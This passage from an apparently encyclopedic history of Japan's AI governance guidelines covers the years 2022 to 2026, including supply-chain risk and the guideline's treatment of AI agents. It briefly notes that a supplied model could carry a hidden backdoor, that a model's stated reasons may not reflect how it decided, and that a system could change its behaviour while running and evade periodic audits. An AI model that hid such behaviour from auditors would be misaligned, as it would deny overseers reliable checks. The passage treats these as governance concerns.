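A further 15 presenters contributed to the Conference's *Report 2022* (*報告書2022*, 2022) of 25 July, which came with a separate collection of their good practices. The Conference had used the heading "best practice" in 2021, but "good practice" fits better because nobody had ranked the examples. The official summary, *報告書2022（概要）* (2022), separates standard measures, such as an ethics committee, from those that deserve special attention, such as monitoring by a third party.

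SoftBank, a telecommunications company, said it used AI to assess graduates' written applications and interviews. A member of staff always reviewed those the software rejected, so no applicant failed on the software's assessment alone. The railway company JR West was developing software that uses station cameras to spot passengers who may need help, such as people in wheelchairs or with white canes. It estimates the position of a person's body but does not recognise faces or store personal information.

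The main new subject was the AI supply chain, the steps from collecting data to building a model and installing it in a product. A company that buys a model from a supplier may not know what went into it. NTT Data told the Conference that such a model could contain a hidden backdoor or biased training labels, and that the supplier could change the licence terms later. Its defences were legal review, trials and checks on the supplier, but it also wanted quality standards and some form of official or third-party approval. Fujitsu was less concerned, saying that most of its AI business followed a few familiar patterns and that it saw no particular need for new legal measures at that time. Both companies build AI systems for clients, so their disagreement suggests that experienced suppliers differed in how they saw the risk.

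### What self-described cases can show

The Conference chose organisations for their advanced or ambitious work and let them describe it themselves. The cases therefore show that certain controls are feasible in a working company, but not how common those controls are or whether they prevent harm, because no one compared these companies with others that lacked the controls or inspected the companies independently.

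The first limit is easy to miss from the reports' wording. In 2021 the Conference wrote that "many" developers and service providers had adopted guidelines, but it was referring only to the organisations it had heard from. In 2022, when it looked at the whole country, it wrote that only some companies and associations had published any.

Companies describing their own work also have a reason to present successes. In 2021, at least six of the 23 presenters came from corporate groups with an executive among the Conference's members. Neither fact makes their accounts false, and some were frank about faults. But companies choose which faults to mention, and they are least likely to mention serious failures. This made the Rikunabi analysis valuable, and more cases like it would have made the collection more balanced.

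The Conference answered part of this criticism. In 2020 it acknowledged that its material might not cover everything that trustworthy AI requires, but argued that concrete examples would still help people who were seriously considering how to develop or use AI. In 2022 it added that a practice might not suit every company, because companies differ in size, industry and the type of AI they use, but that measures common to many presenters could serve as a standard reference. This is a fair defence of the cases as a source of ideas, but it does not show that the measures work, because a popular measure can still be ineffective.

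Outside checks could help to answer that question. The Conference had found none in 2020, but in 2022 the audit firm KPMG AZSA described a method for examining AI systems from eight angles, including fairness, accuracy and security. The firm argued that a model that keeps learning needs continuous monitoring because an annual audit is not enough. Here too, the presenter was describing its own approach rather than reporting audit results.

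### The 2022 review of the guidelines

For Report 2022 the Conference also reviewed its two guidelines, partly with evidence from outside the hearings. It compared them with four kinds of material:

- 67 foreign and international texts on AI ethics and governance, most of them published since August 2019;
- 22 texts from Japanese companies and other organisations;
- the practices that companies had described in earlier hearings;
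- problems and accidents in 11 areas, such as hiring, medicine, self-driving vehicles and the prediction of crime.

The Conference identified 22 values in the foreign and Japanese texts, 16 of which had already appeared in a comparison it made in 2019. The new ones included robustness, responsibility, traceability, and monitoring and audit. The meaning of accountability varied between texts. The Japanese guidelines treated it mainly as a duty to explain, while some foreign texts also expected those responsible to take corrective action after an accident.

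The main values were much the same across the 22 Japanese texts and largely matched the Conference's. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 21 texts, transparency and accountability in 20, and security in 19. Only three texts included monitoring and audit, and only four included cooperation between AI systems, the concern behind the Conference's most distinctive principle, collaboration.

The study of accidents produced the most important finding. In most cases the existing principles already covered the value at stake, so the Conference concluded that the problem was how to make them effective. This was a lenient test, since a principle as broad as fairness or safety will cover almost any accident. The conclusion is still sound, because a longer list of principles would not have helped an organisation that failed to apply the ones it had.

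The Conference then listed four points for revision and left all of them open:

1. **Content:** whether to add values such as diversity and robustness, or guidance on emergencies and supply chains, even though earlier discussions had favoured as few principles as possible.
2. **Status and name:** whether a text still titled a draft "for international discussions" should also openly serve companies in Japan.
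3. **Audience:** how to help less expert developers and people who do not realise they are using AI, and whether to merge the two guidelines (as happened later).
4. **Effectiveness:** whether to add checklists or certification, and how to respond to the European Union's planned regulation.

When members discussed a revision, one thought that the draft development guidelines had largely fulfilled their historical role. Another wanted fewer principles and more attention to how companies could build them into their management. A member also pointed out that people may not be able to intervene quickly enough when a system is running, and said the guidance should set out what kind of human intervention makes sense. The Conference itself said that any new text should remain neutral between technologies, avoid hindering innovation and not place an excessive burden on developers or users.

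The Conference set out next steps on ethics and governance, sharing cases, and training. It would continue the revision and look for ways companies, whole industries and government could make the principles effective. It and the ministry would publicise the good practices and consult users, consumer groups and other ministries, because the government planned to use more AI itself. The Conference also urged companies to work with universities and other outside institutions on training, and again called for training for public officials.

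Companies were also to examine the risks in their supply chains and to use outside services if they could not build their own checks. Someone had proposed tax relief or preference in public procurement for companies that took AI governance seriously, which would have given them a financial incentive to follow soft law. The Conference mentioned this only in a footnote and said it needed careful study.

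## 2023: generative AI and a single guideline for business

The Conference's 2022 review had left open whether to merge its two guidelines. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, made the question urgent. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months ordinary people were using AI directly. Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023, so officials had to work on an international position and new guidance for Japanese companies at the same time.

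### The Hiroshima AI Process and the list of issues

At the Hiroshima summit on 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on generative AI, by the end of the year. Japan sent the members a questionnaire, and the OECD analysed the answers. Every respondent named disinformation as a risk, and most named threats to intellectual property and privacy, according to *International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI*, an article from the Japanese foundation JIPDEC.

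On 30 October the G7 leaders issued 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under these, developers should assess risks before release, publish a system's capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and work on watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content. In December the G7 extended the principles to everyone involved with AI and added a twelfth, on digital literacy and helping to detect vulnerabilities. In slides from December 2023, the ministry describes the result as the first international framework for advanced AI systems. Countries and companies join it voluntarily.

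At home, the government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight experts, in May 2023. Its chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, was also a member of the Conference. The AI Strategy Council's *Provisional List of Issues on AI* (2023), dated 26 May, covers seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data;
- crime that is easier to commit and harder to spot, such as fraud with imitated voices;
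- false information that destabilises society;
- more sophisticated cyberattacks;
- pupils using AI for homework, which undermines assessment and perhaps creativity;
- copyright infringement;
- unemployment.

The Council acknowledged that experts had discussed several of these risks before, but thought generative AI had made them more pressing. It cited a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that had affected share prices. It called for "guardrails" under which developers and providers would first comply with existing laws and guidelines, and the government would consider further steps where those fell short. It also considered failure to use AI a risk, because Japan's productivity might fall behind and its digital trade deficit, already put at about four trillion yen, might grow.

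The Council also asked the government to consider revising its existing guidelines, such as the AI Utilization Guidelines and a separate text from the economy ministry, in light of generative AI. The models to study included third-party certification and audits. The Council did not name the 2017 draft development guidelines, although these were later merged too.

### What each ministry brought

In July 2021 the economy ministry had issued its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* for companies that develop AI systems, operate them or supply data. It updated them in January 2022. Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer on the Committee on AI Governance, told a joint meeting of the Committee and the Conference on 28 June 2023 that the economy ministry had explained how a company could check its own conduct. The Conference, he said, had set out risks and suitable responses broadly but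 had not turned them into working procedures. He wanted the merged text to keep both strengths.

Takamura, the ministry official who answered most of the questions that day, agreed. In the ministry's *Minutes of the 24th Conference Meeting* (2023), he says the greatest benefit of the merger was being able to add instructions for assessing and managing AI to the ministry's own account of risks and benefits. This slightly understates the practical work already done, since the AI Utilization Guidelines had a practical annex and the Conference had spent three years collecting company procedures. But the Conference had never turned those procedures into a method a company could follow from start to finish.

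The two ministries ran the project jointly. The Conference and the Committee advised one, and a new panel advised the other.

### The June objections

The 28 June meeting took place online and lasted 90 minutes. The secretariat showed members an unpublished outline of the new guideline. It wanted a draft by the end of the year, so it proposed to continue the discussion by mailing list. Members generally supported a single text but had several objections to its direction.

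Hiroshi Nakagawa, a researcher at the institute RIKEN, thought the debate had become too preoccupied with ChatGPT. He expected companies to treat such models as infrastructure and adapt them, for example by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Problems would arise when the results left the company and affected customers or other firms, raising questions of contract, copyright and liability that the Council had barely covered. Iida, the ministry's negotiator, accepted that generative AI was only one kind of AI, but the G7 leaders had asked for a common position on it and there was no time to cover everything. He therefore expected the wider discussion to return to the OECD. Takamura added, as a personal view, that the guideline should set out the duties that those who make, provide and use AI have to society and to individuals. This answered part of Nakagawa's concern,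 because such duties do not depend on the technology.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, considered even generative AI too narrow a subject. Programs such as Auto-GPT were already combining language models with the ability to act autonomously. He also raised the risk that someone abroad might build artificial general intelligence, which revived the dispute of 2017. Takamura replied that the first task was to quickly compile what the ministries could publish now. He said he expected the first version to be unsatisfactory and need more discussion. This choice was defensible given the six-month deadline, but the guideline did not define autonomous agents until 2026.

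Soichiro Kozuka, a law professor, recalled that the Conference had decided in 2019 to leave consumers out of its guidance. He said the debate about ChatGPT in schools showed that end users had since become prominent. No official replied directly to this point, and the finished guideline still addresses organisations, not consumers.

Shuya Hayashi of Nagoya University wanted clearer rules on enforcement, specifically jurisdiction and legal remedies, because AI networks cross borders while patents and most other intellectual property rights apply country by country. Takamura left intellectual property to the government body already studying it and did not address the broader problem of how someone harmed by AI could obtain a remedy across borders.

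Morimoto, another Committee member, saw overregulation as the greater danger. He argued that most of the data used in AI came from abroad, so Japan had less to lose from others taking its information than from rules that made AI unusable. His argument leaves out harms such as fraud and discrimination, which do not depend on whose data trained the system. Takamura agreed with Morimoto, arguing that if Japan restricted AI, people would turn to foreign services, much as employees use software their employer has not approved. The restrictions would then have little effect unless the state also controlled consumers.

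Yet Takamura did not rule out binding legislation. When Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University asked whether the guideline was a proposal to the G7 or a purely Japanese text, he described three levels: G7 agreement on ideals, revised OECD principles, and a Japanese guideline showing how to apply them. He then said the ministry had not abandoned "hard law" and pointed out that the Council had also provided for measures where existing law was insufficient. This was a change of emphasis from 2017, when the Conference had called it inappropriate to aim at regulation, but he announced no plan to legislate.

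### From outline to published guideline

An outline from September 2023 had separate guidance for five groups: those who develop algorithms, train AI, build it into systems or services, run services with it, or use it at work. The Conference and the Committee heard a progress report on 30 October, the day the G7 leaders issued their code of conduct, and the secretariat presented the draft on 20 December. The ministry's *Summary of the 25th Conference Meeting* (2023) and *Summary of the 26th Conference Meeting* (2023), which cover these two meetings, give no individual opinions, so it is hard to tell which of the June objections led to changes.

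The ministries took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and published version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April. According to their *AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0): Outline* (2024), they merged and updated three sets of guidelines, those of 2017 and 2019 and the economy ministry's of 2022.

The main text explains what kind of society to aim for and what companies should do, and a much more detailed appendix explains how. Part 1 defines AI and related terms. Part 2 applies to everyone and contains ten common principles, the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI, and advice on how managers can set up AI governance. Parts 3 to 5 each address one role:

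- A **developer** builds, trains and tests AI models.
- A **provider** builds AI into a system or service and offers it to others.
- A **business user** uses AI in its work.

One company can have several roles. A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells a service based on it is both a developer and a provider, and its corporate customer is a business user. The roles keep the 2019 division between AI service providers and business users and add the developers of 2017. Data providers have no part of their own, although the 2019 guidelines had addressed them and Ochiai had wanted to include them.

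The ten principles are human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Nine of these match the government's Social Principles of 2019, if its combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency is split into three. The tenth, safety, was in both of the Conference's lists. Among the Conference's other ideas, proper use and proper learning became points under safety, and dignity and autonomy became a point under human-centredness. Collaboration, which came first in the 2017 list, is no longer a separate principle.

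The guideline also kept the voluntary approach. According to the economy ministry's slides of July 2025, companies decide for themselves what to do, in proportion to the size and likelihood of each risk. The appendix contains checklists and examples of practice from companies such as NTT Data, Fujitsu and SoftBank, all of which had earlier presented their work to the Conference.

### Revisions up to version 1.2

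The ministries call the guideline a "living document". They issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2, the latest, on 31 March 2026. Their presentation of the changes shows that version 1.2 addresses autonomy, an issue Yamakawa had raised. This version defines an AI agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. It also covers physical AI, such as robots that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act on the physical world.

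In December 2025, an official explained the limits of this definition to the Committee. He said that people currently set an agent's goal and the agent chooses only the means, but that when several agents work together, one might alter another's goal. He planned to return to the definition if that happened, according to the ministry's *Minutes of the 28th Committee Meeting* (2025).

The new risks include actions nobody intended, more routes for attackers, and data that an agent sends outside the company. Providers should limit an agent's permissions and build in points where a person can intervene, and business users should regularly review what the agent has done. Developers are also warned that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are a plausible explanation, not an account of how it reached the decision. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology gave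 the Conference a similar warning in 2021.

Agents also raised doubts about the three roles. In February 2026 Hayashi asked how the guideline's periodic audits would catch a system that changes its behaviour while running, which in his view required real-time technical monitoring. The official Fujimoto conceded that the current scheme could place too much responsibility on providers and said the ministries might need a new role of "AI operator". The ministry's *Minutes of the 29th Committee Meeting* (2026) also record that the Committee's chair, Susumu Hirano, called the three roles part of the foundation of Japan's AI governance but saw a review as unavoidable. The operator role had precedents in the economy ministry's earlier guidelines, which addressed operators, and in the outline of September 2023, which had a separate category for those who run AI services.

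At the same meeting, Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN described recent theoretical work that he thought pointed towards general AI. Hirano suggested that the government's AI Strategy Headquarters could look into the subject if necessary.

At the start of a meeting of its panel in November 2025, the economy ministry said the guideline had grown excessively in content and volume. The ministries responded with a short introductory guide and a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passages.

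The secretariat's March 2026 presentation includes an autumn 2025 survey of companies in five industry associations. 81% of respondents said their department knew the guideline, and 46% had used it for AI governance. Jitsuzumi warned against reading these results as success, because these were the companies the ministries most wanted to reach and all of them ought to be using the guideline. Fujimoto agreed that the focus on IT associations had raised the awareness figure.

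### The AI law of 2025

Parliament passed Japan's first general AI law on 28 May 2025, two years after Takamura's remark about hard law, and it took full effect on 1 September. It has 28 articles and sets no penalties, including for ignoring the guideline. The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) considers Article 7 the only one that in substance addresses companies. It requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. The government has described this as a duty to make an effort, but Hirano noted that the wording is stricter than that for citizens and research bodies, who need only "endeavour" to cooperate.

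The guideline could nevertheless gain legal weight through the courts. Kozuka argued in March 2026 that a developer who has followed steps society accepts as proper should not count as negligent, and that the guideline could supply those steps. Hirano agreed, because Japanese civil law does not define negligence and judges look to general social standards. The argument is persuasive, but Hirano also acknowledged that the courts had decided few AI cases, according to the ministry's *Minutes of the 32nd Conference Meeting* (2026).

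### The Conference after 2023

No other body has replaced the Conference. It met three times between June and December 2023, although the JIPDEC article gives its dates as 2016 to 2022. Its members reapproved its terms of reference by e-mail in autumn 2025. The ministry then changed the division of labour so that the Committee on AI Governance does most of the work on the guideline and the Conference, its parent body, approves important decisions such as new versions. Osamu Sudoh is still listed as chair in the membership list of 7 August 2026.

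A joint working group under the Committee and the economy ministry's panel began work the same month. Under its terms of reference, it is to prepare an update of the risks listed in the appendix to version 1.2. The chair is Nakagawa, who had objected in 2023 to the focus on ChatGPT. The eight other members include people from SoftBank, Rakuten and a group that helps older people use technology.
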